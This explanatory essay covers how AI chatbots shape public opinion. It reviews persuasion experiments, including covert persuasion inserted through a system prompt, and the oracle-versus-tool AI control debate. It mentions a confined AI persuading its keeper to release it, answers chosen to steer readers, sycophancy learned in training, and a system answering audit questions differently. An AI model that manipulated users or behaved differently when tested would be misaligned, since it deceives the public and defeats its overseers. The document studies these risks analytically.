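# How AI systems can influence public opinion, and whether their design can prevent it

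## What counts as influence, a pathway and an architectural limit

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write text can affect public opinion, purchases and policy just by responding to users. For example, a person might ask a chatbot about a tax proposal and repeat the reply to friends, a newspaper might print a summary that a chatbot drafted, or a company might redesign a product on a chatbot's advice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI by early 2026. A small effect on each person could therefore add up to a large effect on the public.

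Which chains of people carry the output of AI systems to the public, and how much does that output change what the public believes, wants and does? Can restrictions built into the systems or their training prevent that influence, or only reduce and redirect it?

### A language model and what surrounds it

Most of these systems run on a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text how to continue a given text. Developers train the model in two main stages. In pre-training, it practices prediction on billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, and each wrong prediction slightly changes its internal settings. Post-training then shapes how it answers and behaves, through further training on chosen examples and through reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely and penalized outputs less likely. The reward often depends on which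 answers people prefer.

The text a user types is a prompt. The system prompt comes before it and contains standing instructions from the operator, who runs the service. An operator can change a model's behavior substantially by rewriting these instructions, without retraining the model. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and left its system prompt unchanged for some participants. For others, they added an instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. A second model checked the inserted passages, and the software deleted closing paragraphs that this model classed as forced. Filters like this, along with web search, memory and a chat window, turn a model into a system people can use.

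An agent is a model with tools and software that let it work through many steps towards a goal. It might browse the web, buy things or write to strangers. An AI system's influence depends partly on its output channels and its access. Output channels are the forms its output can take, from a bare yes or no to a paragraph, a conversation or a public post. Access is what it can read or operate, such as personal data, earlier conversations, the web, tools and accounts. An oracle, which is an AI system restricted to answering questions, may have few output channels and little access.

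### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence is any change in what people believe, want or do that would not have happened without an AI system's output, whether or not anyone intended it. Economists often use a narrower definition. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009), a survey of field evidence on advertising and campaigning, counts a message as persuasive only if its sender has at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour. That definition suits advertisers and candidates but fits AI badly. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) cites the case of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who came to believe in 2022 that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, though Google had no wish to convince him of this. The paper therefore defines AI persuasion by the change in users' beliefs, regardless of intent.

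Persuasion is influence by giving people reasons or appeals that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that deceives people or bypasses their judgement. Simon (2026) makes the same distinction in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, instead use "persuasion" to cover both rational persuasion and manipulation, and treat coercion and exploitation as separate forms of influence. The difference matters when reading experiments, because most of them count any change of view as a "persuasive effect", however the system brought it about.

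The two also mix in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues describe a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session. An appeal can legitimately use emotion, since people reason partly with their feelings. It becomes illegitimate, in the terms of *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), when it hides the influencer's intentions or uses emotional weaknesses to get past scrutiny.

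Suppose a voter describes her views to a chatbot, learns that another party shares more of them than her usual one, and switches. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, simulated this for 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash each person's position on taxes, immigration and climate, and how much each issue mattered to them, and asked it to recommend a party. For a slim majority, the recommended party was closer to their views than the one they had voted for. Such advice influences the voter if she follows it, but even when it changes her vote, it is persuasion rather than manipulation as long as she can see and question the grounds for it.

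However, Gemini recommended the right-wing AfD about one and a half times as often as a standard matching formula did, and hardly ever recommended two smaller parties, Die Linke and the BSW. Atkinson and Saproza regard such biases as extremely difficult to trace. A voter can't detect a bias that shows up only across thousands of answers by inspecting the reasons in the one she receives. Accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, doubt that a clear line exists, because a persuader can build a misleading case by selecting among true facts.

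Unintended slant in a summary is even harder to fit under these definitions. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) compared models' summaries of product reviews and news interviews with the originals. Most of the models changed the framing, for instance from neutral to negative, in 14.5 to 16 per cent of summaries, and one small model did so in 34.5 per cent. Those models are now old, so the rates may not apply to newer ones. Newer models still produce slanted summaries, though the slant is not necessarily to the left or right. In *Left, Right, or Center?*, Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026) found that news summaries from nine models drifted towards the political centre. Users can also introduce slant through their questions. In *Framing the Narrative* (2026), the answers of all seven models in the main analysis moved towards whatever position the question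 assumed, so the answer to a loaded question may present its premise as a finding.

Summaries like these can influence their readers, but whether they manipulate them depends on the definition. El-Sayed and colleagues quote one account in which manipulation means influencing someone "intentionally and covertly", which would exclude these summaries because nobody intended the influence. Their own definition for AI outputs doesn't require intent and covers text that misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision. This seems the better approach for judging a design, because a reader misled by accident has no more chance to reject the slant than one misled on purpose, and a search for bad intentions would miss the problem. "Manipulation" is still an odd word to use when there is no manipulator, and Jones and Bergen concede that "misleading output" may be a better name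 for unplanned falsehoods.

Deceptive appeals are easy to classify, but their effects are hard to measure. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems*, by Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, describes automated calls that reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters in January 2024, days before the primary. An AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice urged them to "save their vote" for November, and the caller ID falsely pointed to a local political official. The calls were manipulation under any of the definitions above, but the number of people called doesn't show how many stayed home.

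*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates two harms: the attempt to subvert someone's reasoning, which is harmful in itself, and any bad decision that results. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act leans towards the second, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. The paper's experiments with 10,101 people in three countries also support the separation, because the frequency of manipulative tactics in a model's replies did not consistently predict how likely people were to change their beliefs or behaviour. One therefore cannot infer how much a model influences people from how often it uses such tactics.

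### Who carries the words, and whose aim they serve

A pathway is the chain of people and institutions through which a system's output reaches the public. Users spread output when they act on an answer or pass it on, sometimes word for word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes an estimate that complaints written with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to win compensation than complaints people wrote without it. Publishers, such as newsrooms, search engines and social platforms, show AI text to people who may never have opened a chatbot. Less obviously, designers spread output when they act on it in their own work, and they use the rewards and filters they build to choose what the system tells everyone else.

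None of this shows whose aim the words serve, which may be the operator's or that of a third party who pays. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and Velez and colleagues see this as a crude version of what a company could do subtly. Many companies have also begun to place sponsored content in AI chats.

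The aim may also be one the system has learned, which does not require it to want anything. Jones and Bergen trace persuasive behaviour to examples in the training text, direct rewards and instructions in the prompt. If the people who rate answers prefer to hear that they are right, training makes the system agree more often, and it then behaves as though it were seeking approval. There may also be no aim at all, as with the slanted summary.

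The means of influence and the aim behind it vary independently, so a remedy for one may not affect the other. Training that removes a system's own reward for swaying people would not stop an operator from instructing it to promote a policy. AI systems can also influence the public without any single output being bad. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that one AI-written comment to a government agency may be harmless, but millions can distort the agency's view of public demand, even if every model involved behaves well.

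### Counting changed opinions

A simple rule keeps the size of these effects in view:

opinions changed = people reached × share exposed × average effect on those exposed

Exposure here means receiving the persuasive message, which is much less common than using the system. If a hypothetical chatbot has 1,000,000 users, 5 per cent of them raise a given topic and 10 per cent of those change their minds, then 5,000 people, or 0.5 per cent of users, have changed their minds. Effects then fade. In one experiment in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), a rise in support of about 13 percentage points had shrunk to about 5 a month later. At that rate, about 1,900 of the 5,000 would still hold their new view after a month.

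Chen and colleagues made a similar calculation using real exposure figures. They bought advertisements offering people a dollar to talk with a political chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 held a conversation of at least two messages, which makes exposure by far the smallest factor in the calculation. At that rate, advertising to 130 million American adults would yield about 1.1 million conversations and, with a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, about 57,000 votes.

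Researchers report the average effect in several units. Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. If support goes from 40 to 45 per cent, it has risen by 5 percentage points, or an eighth of its original level. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If the answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average. A rise of 0.36 standard deviations would then move someone from the middle of a group of 100 to about 64th place, counting up from the lowest.

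The experiment by Velez and colleagues gives both units for the same effects:

| What participants received | Standard deviations | Points on a five-point scale | Percentage points of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of stealth persuasion, slipped into other conversations | 0.034 | 0.05 | 1 |
| One overt conversation devoted to the issue | 0.36 | 0.49 | 21 |

The overt effect is about ten times the stealth effect in standard deviations but 21 times in percentage points. There is no fixed conversion between the two measures because percentage points count only people who switch sides, and the stealth effect of 1 percentage point is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Some studies also use "percentage points" to mean movement along a 0–100 scale of agreement rather than a share of people. Simon compares a ten-point shift on such a scale to entering a bar mildly opposed to beer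 and leaving lukewarm about it, still preferring white wine.

The stealth figure is an average over everyone assigned to the altered chatbot, including the 40 per cent who never encountered the topic, so multiplying it by the share exposed would count exposure twice. If the opinions of unexposed people did not change, dividing the figure by the 60 per cent who were exposed gives an effect of roughly 0.06 standard deviations per exposed person. That is about a sixth of the overt effect, so limited exposure cannot fully explain the gap between the two.

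Some people never see a message, and some who do already agree with it. DellaVigna and Gentzkow's "persuasion rate" corrects for both by dividing the change in behaviour by the share of people exposed and by the share not yet convinced. In their example, mailers raise turnout by 1 percentage point. If 10 per cent of the target group received one and 80 per cent would have voted anyway, the rate is 0.01 ÷ (0.1 × 0.2), or 50 per cent. A small overall effect can therefore come from a highly persuasive message that few people saw.

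### Architectural limits

An architectural limit is a restriction built into a system or its training, as opposed to a law, a label or a user's caution. It may restrict what the system can say, for example to yes or no. It may restrict what the system can know and access, for example by giving it no memory of past users. Or the training may be designed so that the system earns no reward from the effects of its answers.

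Some limits are firmer than others. A channel that carries only yes or no makes it impossible to send a paragraph, while an instruction to a model only discourages an output. Before the 2024 US presidential election, OpenAI said it had instructed ChatGPT not to recommend candidates even on request, but Atkinson and Saproza found that the models they tested would usually name a party when pressed.

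Under the accounting rule, a limit prevents influence entirely only if it reduces one of the factors to zero. Design can also raise a factor. After five weeks, only a third of the people using Velez and colleagues' altered chatbot had encountered its topic. The researchers then added an economic news story to the daily digest and conversation openers to the home screen, and within three more weeks the share had reached 60 per cent.

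## The argument that restricting outputs prevents influence, and the replies

The most direct way to stop an AI system from influencing the public would seem to be to restrict what it can send out. The case for doing so has three premises:

1. An AI system affects the world only through its outputs.
2. Its designers can list those outputs and restrict them.
3. Restricted outputs cannot move opinion much.

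If all three hold, a restricted system cannot sway the public. The argument combines two older proposals, the oracle and "tool" AI. Both were responses to the fear that an AI far more intelligent than people might cause a catastrophe. Neither was about public opinion or drew such a strong conclusion.

### Oracles and tools

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012), in *Thinking inside the box*, reviewed ways to control an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

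Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, gives reasons to build oracles anyway. An AI with no physical manipulators and no factory can affect the world only through the people who read its text, so confinement blocks many other routes. An oracle is also easier to specify than an autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to share their values, but Armstrong argues that they would all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately. That agreement would help little with political questions, because two parties can both want accurate answers about a basic income and still dispute which answer is accurate, or which true facts belong in it.

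Holden Karnofsky (2012) proposed a different safeguard in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, his assessment of a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He was then co-executive director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. He compared two kinds of program that calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given a fixed set of data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows the user the calculation, the action's likely consequences and other options that scored well.

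Karnofsky's example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. The driver can change the settings or ignore the route. Because the program isn't designed to maximize anything through the driver's actions, Karnofsky sees no reason to expect it to deceive the driver. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank a poor option first, but that would be a mistake rather than a deception.

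An oracle's designers count on a narrow output channel to contain any goals it may have, whereas a tool, in Karnofsky's account, has no goals to contain. Premise 2 therefore matters much more to the oracle proposal than to the tool proposal, because if he is right, even a tool with a wide output channel would have no reason to mislead anyone.

The tool proposal still has advocates. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the non-profit Future of Life Institute, argues that society can get the benefits of AI without the risks only if AI remains a human tool. According to the notes for the institute's podcast episode *Why We Should Build AI Tools, Not AI Replacements* (2026), he wants purpose-built tools under meaningful human control, along with liability, access limits, external guardrails and international cooperation. Liability and international cooperation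 are not architectural limits, so this version of the proposal does not depend on design alone.

### Informing people changes what they do

Premise 1 is nearly true by definition if "outputs" includes answers. *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong, points out that an oracle is still connected to the world through one channel for questions and another for answers. The mistake is to assume that a system has no effects if it only informs people.

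If a navigation app shows the same shortcut to 10,000 drivers and half of them take it, 5,000 more cars use that street. The app has influenced traffic just by displaying a route. It hasn't manipulated anyone, because the drivers were free to refuse and the app had no aim concerning the street. Karnofsky could accept all of this, since his claim was that a tool has no reason to trick its users.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the charity Karnofsky was assessing, disputed that claim in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He focused on the step in which the tool summarizes its calculation. A powerful system's calculation would be far too long to read, he argued, so the tool would have to choose among possible explanations. Formally, it would model the user and the world, predict how well the user's beliefs would match the world after each explanation, and choose on that basis. The tool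 would therefore select its words by their predicted effect on the user's beliefs.

A safe criterion for that selection is hard to find. Yudkowsky adapts a commenter's example: a user asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system replies that death is certain and near, and the user despairs and commits suicide. The disease is gone, the cure cost nothing and the prediction came true. If the designers score good outcomes instead of accurate beliefs, a useful falsehood can score well. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's related worry that an oracle's responses might manipulate users into asking easy, useless questions.

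These objections apply to a program that predicts how its readers will react and searches for the best wording. Google Maps doesn't do this, because people designed its display in advance. Chatbots fall somewhere in between, because post-training often rewards the replies that people prefer. This selects for an effect on readers even if the model doesn't predict their reactions when it answers. Karnofsky's reassurance is therefore weaker for chatbots than for Google Maps.

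### Why restrictions loosen

Designers can list a system's direct outputs, such as text on a screen, but they can't list everything that other people will do with those outputs. A user can paste an answer into a post, a publisher can send answers straight to a website, and an owner can connect the system to an email account. If an oracle writes computer code and someone runs it, the code has effects in the world even though the oracle only answered a question. A restriction on the system itself covers only its direct outputs, not these later uses.

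Users and owners also have a reason to remove restrictions. Branwen's essay argues that even if developers could build a safe oracle, they would still have an economic incentive to build agents, because an AI that can act does more, better and faster. Yudkowsky had already observed that most software doesn't ask for permission. A computer reallocates its memory without a pop-up, a car applies stability control by itself, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. He thinks software that only makes suggestions seems more common than it is because it is the software people see. In most cases, getting human advice takes too much effort or adds too little.

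The history of chatbots so far supports this objection. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022 as a text-only system without web access, and within a year it had added browsing and plug-ins. The same pressure applies to limits on what a system may say, since someone who wants a voting recommendation will get more use from a chatbot that answers than from one that refuses.

How much competition matters depends on how many users switch systems. Suppose that, in the earlier example of 1,000,000 users and 5,000 changed opinions, two developers have half the users each. If one adopts a limit that cuts its system's effect by 80 per cent, the total falls to 3,000, with 2,500 from the unrestricted system and 500 from the restricted one. If half of the restricted system's users then move to the competitor, the total rises to 4,000, and half of the limit's benefit is lost. The whole benefit would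 be lost only if all of the restricted system's users moved.

Karnofsky answered a version of this objection in which developers build agents to gain power before their rivals do. He said such developers would be ignoring ordinary caution, so the remedy is security measures that stop people from launching unsafe agents. This answer is reasonable, but it makes prevention depend on whoever enforces those measures rather than on the system's design.

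*In defense of Oracle ("Tool") AI research* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, argues that competition is a reason to favour oracles. Byrnes reasons that any safe design will face less safe but more powerful rivals, so society will have to agree on a limit at some point anyway. It might as well do so at the oracle stage, with a simple rule that advanced general-purpose AIs may do nothing "except output pixels onto a screen." Outside auditors would have at least a chance of verifying this, whereas a limit on an agent's impact would be hard to define precisely. In 2022 Byrnes added a note saying that the post contains errors and does not reflect his current thinking.

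Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, replied in the comments on Byrnes's post that people who technically remain in the loop may make little difference in practice. He also expected companies and governments to insist that each upgrade was still within the permitted limits.

Even if everyone obeyed it, Byrnes's rule would not protect public opinion, because it still allows text on a screen, which is how a chatbot persuades people. Byrnes doesn't claim otherwise, since he assumes from the start that the oracles give honest and non-manipulative answers. A rule aimed at opinion would be harder to write. If it banned answers to political questions, for example, it would be unclear whether a chatbot could explain why bread has become more expensive.

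### Who is listening

Premise 3 is ambiguous. If it means a restricted system cannot change any one person's opinion much, the conclusion does not follow, because small effects on many users can add up. If it means the system cannot change public opinion as a whole, the premise nearly restates the conclusion and needs its own evidence.

On either reading, the premise overlooks that an output's influence depends on whether anyone reads it and acts on it. If a minister asks an AI system whether to approve a new pesticide and follows its recommendation, a single "yes" changes what millions of people eat. Armstrong, who suggests limiting an oracle to "yes", "no" and "undetermined", concedes that it could still push human development in certain directions through the content of its answers. Writers on oracles also cite informal role plays in which a confined AI persuades its keeper to release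 it, though these are poor evidence about public opinion.

The type of channel does not determine the effect either. Velez and colleagues used text chat for both stealth and overt persuasion, with very different effects. A designer who knew only that the system was restricted to chat could not have predicted the result.

A defender can reply that the limit still helps any given audience, because halving the effect on each person halves the total effect. This is right as long as the audience and its trust in the system stay the same. But a system with a reputation for giving only neutral facts might attract more users, or more influential ones. If the limit halves the effect per person but the number of people exposed triples, the total effect rises by half.

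### Filtering, checking and partial protection

Karnofsky describes a tool whose user can "consider, use and export or discard" what it displays. Armstrong's reply, *Tools versus agents*, illustrates the appeal of this with an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent might carry out the first, but a person who sees both will reject it. Armstrong worries, however, that the user depends on the tool's summary, which can mislead.

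The public gets some protection from the same kind of filtering, because users do not pass on everything they read. However, filtering can increase the share of answers that are false, even as it reduces their number, if users are more likely to pass on false answers than true ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are false, and users pass on one in ten true answers but one in five false ones, because the false ones are more surprising. Other people then receive 95 true answers and 10 false ones, so the share that is false rises from 5 per cent to about 9.5 per cent.

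Defenders can also point out that a relayed answer leaves a record that others can check. A date or a quotation is easy to check, but some answers are much harder. Yudkowsky gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose full explanation for recommending a move is a search tree with billions of positions. He also imagines an AI that proposes a protein to cure cancer, where people could not work out for themselves whether it would fold as promised. A laboratory could at least make the protein and test it. For many political questions, such as whether a tax will harm the country over 20 years, nobody can run an equivalent test before the vote.

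Armstrong suggests checking a random sample instead. Overseers would ask only questions that people could answer themselves given enough time, and then test perhaps a thousand of the answers exhaustively. They must choose the sample after the system has answered, because a system that could tell which questions were tests might answer those differently.

If a system gets 3 answers in 1,000 wrong, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 answers contains no errors is 0.997^1000, or about 5 per cent. A sample of that size with no errors therefore gives 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below roughly 0.3 per cent, however many questions people ask. A million answers could still contain almost 3,000 errors.

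Sampling can also reveal a slant that no single user could see. Suppose a standard formula would recommend a party to 20 per cent of voters, but a chatbot recommends it to 30 per cent. In a random sample of 1,000 of the chatbot's recommendations, chance would rarely move the party's share by more than 3 percentage points, so auditors would notice the difference. They would still need to agree that the formula was the right standard.

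Another of Armstrong's checks is to ask several differently built oracles the same question, with no way for them to communicate. A lie would go unnoticed only if they all told the same lie. This should catch independent errors but is less useful against shared ones. If every model leans towards whatever a question assumes, as those in *Framing the Narrative* did, comparing their answers could make the slant look like a consensus.

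None of these safeguards is complete, and Armstrong doesn't think they have to be. "Precautions are useful, even if they are imperfect," he writes, and a box that prevents physical escape is worth having even if the AI can still persuade someone to release it. This is a good argument for boxes when the danger is physical, but a much weaker one when the concern is public opinion, because a boxed AI can still persuade people. A partial limit on influence has to restrict the words themselves, limit what the system knows about its readers, or change what its training rewards.

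### Three different claims about design

The two sides often argue about different claims because "design can prevent influence" can mean three things. Each claim needs different evidence, and an objection that refutes one may not refute the others.

Design can prevent all influence only if a system's output reaches nobody. Any system worth using influences people, because they ask it questions in order to believe or do something different as a result. One driver taking a suggested route is enough to show influence.

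**Design prevents steering towards an aim.** A system can influence millions of people without meeting this description. What matters is how it selects its answers:

- selecting for accuracy: choose the answer that best fits the facts
- steering: choose the answer whose expected effects, once someone reads it, score highest

One can distinguish an answer chosen for accuracy from one chosen to serve an aim by keeping the question and the facts fixed and changing only how the reader would react. If the reader becomes more gullible, the most accurate answer stays the same, but the answer that best serves an aim may change. The distinction fails when an answer affects its own accuracy, as with the patient who was told that death was certain. Some designs try to prevent steering through training. The counterfactual oracle, for example, is rewarded only for answers that nobody reads.

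Yudkowsky's objection addresses this claim, but the navigation example does not. Branwen notes that people could misuse even a safe, successfully confined oracle, so it also matters whose aim is meant.

**Design reduces the size of the effect.** This is the most modest claim and the easiest to test. The objections about competition and listeners change how to measure the effect, but they do not refute the claim. A developer could randomly assign people to use either the restricted or the unrestricted system, then compare the two groups' opinions some weeks later. Anyone who left the restricted system for a competitor would still have to be counted in the restricted group. Otherwise the experiment would leave out the people whom the restrictions had failed to protect.

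## Persuading users in conversation

The simplest way for a chatbot to influence public opinion is to change the mind of the person talking with it. Researchers usually measure this by paying people to state an opinion, discuss it with a chatbot and state it again. These experiments find large effects, but an eight-week trial of more ordinary use found a very small one. Much of the debate about AI persuasion is about why the results differ.

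### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, involving 6,923 participants, that compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders. In the first, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on UK policy. They then exchanged text messages, typically for 14 minutes, with an AI or a person who argued for that position, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether their partner was an AI or a person. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, to show how far ratings shift without persuasion.

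The human persuaders included ordinary crowd workers and 87 of the best performers from a tournament in which 1,154 people competed to persuade strangers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The third experiment included canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations with the public in their careers.

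| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect, in points | The AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI systems moved people by about 13 points in every comparison. Of the participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a person. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters trained for two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed what the AI would have written at any point in their old conversations. They then moved people by 1 point more than before, which could be chance.

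All of this took place between strangers, in text, on a platform that blocked copying and pasting. None of the persuaders had the trust that a friend or a doctor has, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that the AI's advantage may not hold against people the listener already trusts.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants talked about Save the Children with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity in earlier years. They could then give it any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) considers this result overstated because decisions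 about fractions of a pound may not resemble ordinary donations. That is a fair objection to the size of the effect, though the participants did give up real money.

Most of the change in opinion did not last. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, and 2,782 of them re-rated the policies. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after four and a half months. A persuasive chatbot's influence may therefore depend on how often people return to the subject with it, which these experiments did not test.

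### How a conversation changes a mind

Unlike a leaflet, which gives every reader the same argument, a chatbot can respond to the doubts each person raises. Simon describes a study of more than 42,000 people in the UK in which conversations with AI were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than single, fixed messages, depending on the model.

The number of factual claims in the conversation also seems to matter a great deal. Hackenburg and colleagues counted every checkable claim and found that the AI systems made about 37 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, differences in the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the differences in persuasive effect. When the researchers limited the AI to a debater's speed and message length, it made about 12 claims per conversation and was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters.

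Nobody knows exactly why making more claims is more persuasive. Each claim might persuade people a little more, or a longer list might be more likely to include one that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong.

The claims did not have to be true to persuade. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well than the total number of claims. Participants whose partners made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner had "lied or made things up" (the correlation was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). This complicates the distinction between persuasion and manipulation, because participants received reasons that they could in principle inspect and reject, but nobody can check 37 claims in 15 minutes, and they could not tell which ones were misleading.

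People may also resist less when they know they are talking to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on everyday questions, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Every participant talked with a language model that argued against their view, but the researchers told some of them that it was another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less, apparently because they saw little point in it, and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it had no real opinions or only fixed ones.

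The effect might be weaker for politics, since more people have strong feelings about politics than about when to exercise. It is also unlikely to explain why AI beat the debaters, since participants in that contest did not know for certain whether they were talking to an AI.

### Changed opinions and changed behaviour

A campaign usually needs people to do something, such as vote, give money or sign a petition. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 adults in the UK. Each participant talked with an AI for about seven minutes about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as signing only if they then opened a separate website, entered their name and email address and agreed to receive updates from the organisation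 behind the petition.

In the first experiment, the persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points over a control group. In the second, which used new persuasion strategies, the increase was 19.7 percentage points. Participants in the first experiment also gave the organisation about 8 pence more from a bonus payment. These are real actions, but they required little from participants, who were already at a screen and being paid for their attention.

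The experiments also showed no detectable correlation between how much a chatbot changed opinions and how many signatures it produced. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. Neither is distinguishable from zero.

This comparison is between versions of the chatbot rather than between people, and there were only 15 versions. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of 0.05 among 15 points is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.55, so a moderate relationship could exist without being detected.

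Other results make it more plausible that the difference between opinion and action is real. Telling the AI to give as much information as possible about the issue was one of the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for collecting signatures. It increased signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 23.7 for a strategy that combined all the others. Across the different versions, how much people felt they had learned was closely correlated with how much their opinions changed, but had no detectable relationship with signing.

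The effects also appeared in different people. Opinions changed mainly among those who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who already had. Political scientists call the second effect mobilisation. Counting only changed opinions would miss this form of influence, because a chatbot could help a campaign by getting its supporters to act without changing anyone's mind.

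### Eight weeks of everyday use

Researchers chose the topic of conversation in all these experiments, whereas Velez and colleagues wanted to know what happens when users choose it. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and ended up with 3,160 people who used their chatbot regularly. Participants first spent four weeks getting used to it, and could bring over their preferences from the AI they normally used.

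The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three groups for eight weeks. For 1,422 people, the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against their view of a universal basic income. Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary version, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end. Participants in all three groups received $4 for each week in which they held at least ten conversations.

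The single overt conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, and stealth persuasion had only about a tenth of that effect. The weak result was not due to unpersuasive models, since in a separate test the same two models moved opinions on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations in one conversation devoted to the subject.

The hidden instruction had few opportunities to take effect. The chatbot raised basic income in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, although the researchers had chosen the topic because jobs, money and automation all lead to it naturally. They estimate that reaching 60 per cent of participants would have taken another 11 weeks without the news story and conversation openers they added partway through.

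Limited exposure explains only part of the tenfold gap, as the earlier rough calculation showed. The researchers estimate that the effect on people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side was 0.068 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the overt effect.

Timing explains part of the remaining difference. Participants answered the final questions right after the overt conversation, but someone in the stealth group might have read the chatbot's remark weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the last 24 hours, the estimate per person reached was 0.14, or two-fifths of the overt effect. These people may differ from the others, so that figure is only suggestive.

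The stealth conversations also contained less argument. In a typical one, the sentences that named basic income totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt conversation. The third of participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but were no more persuaded. The result was limited by how much of a case the chatbot could make while the user was trying to talk about something else.

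A company could tell its chatbot to persuade more forcefully, but users would be more likely to notice. Even the restrained version made participants slightly more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues see this as a commercial cost that discourages manipulation. But the evidence for this cost is limited, because the stealth group did not use the chatbot detectably less during the eight weeks and trusted it about as much as the others.

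The experiment may understate what a determined company could do. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and did not train it to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. The experiment may also overstate the effect in normal life, since participants had a financial reason to keep talking and few Americans have firm views on the subject.

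### How often people talk politics with chatbots

A chatbot has more opportunity to persuade when the user brings up politics first. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) gives figures for Claude, based on 250,000 conversations during one week in September. About 5.75 per cent of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 per cent were about elections or voting. Only about 0.01 per cent included a request for advice on how to vote.

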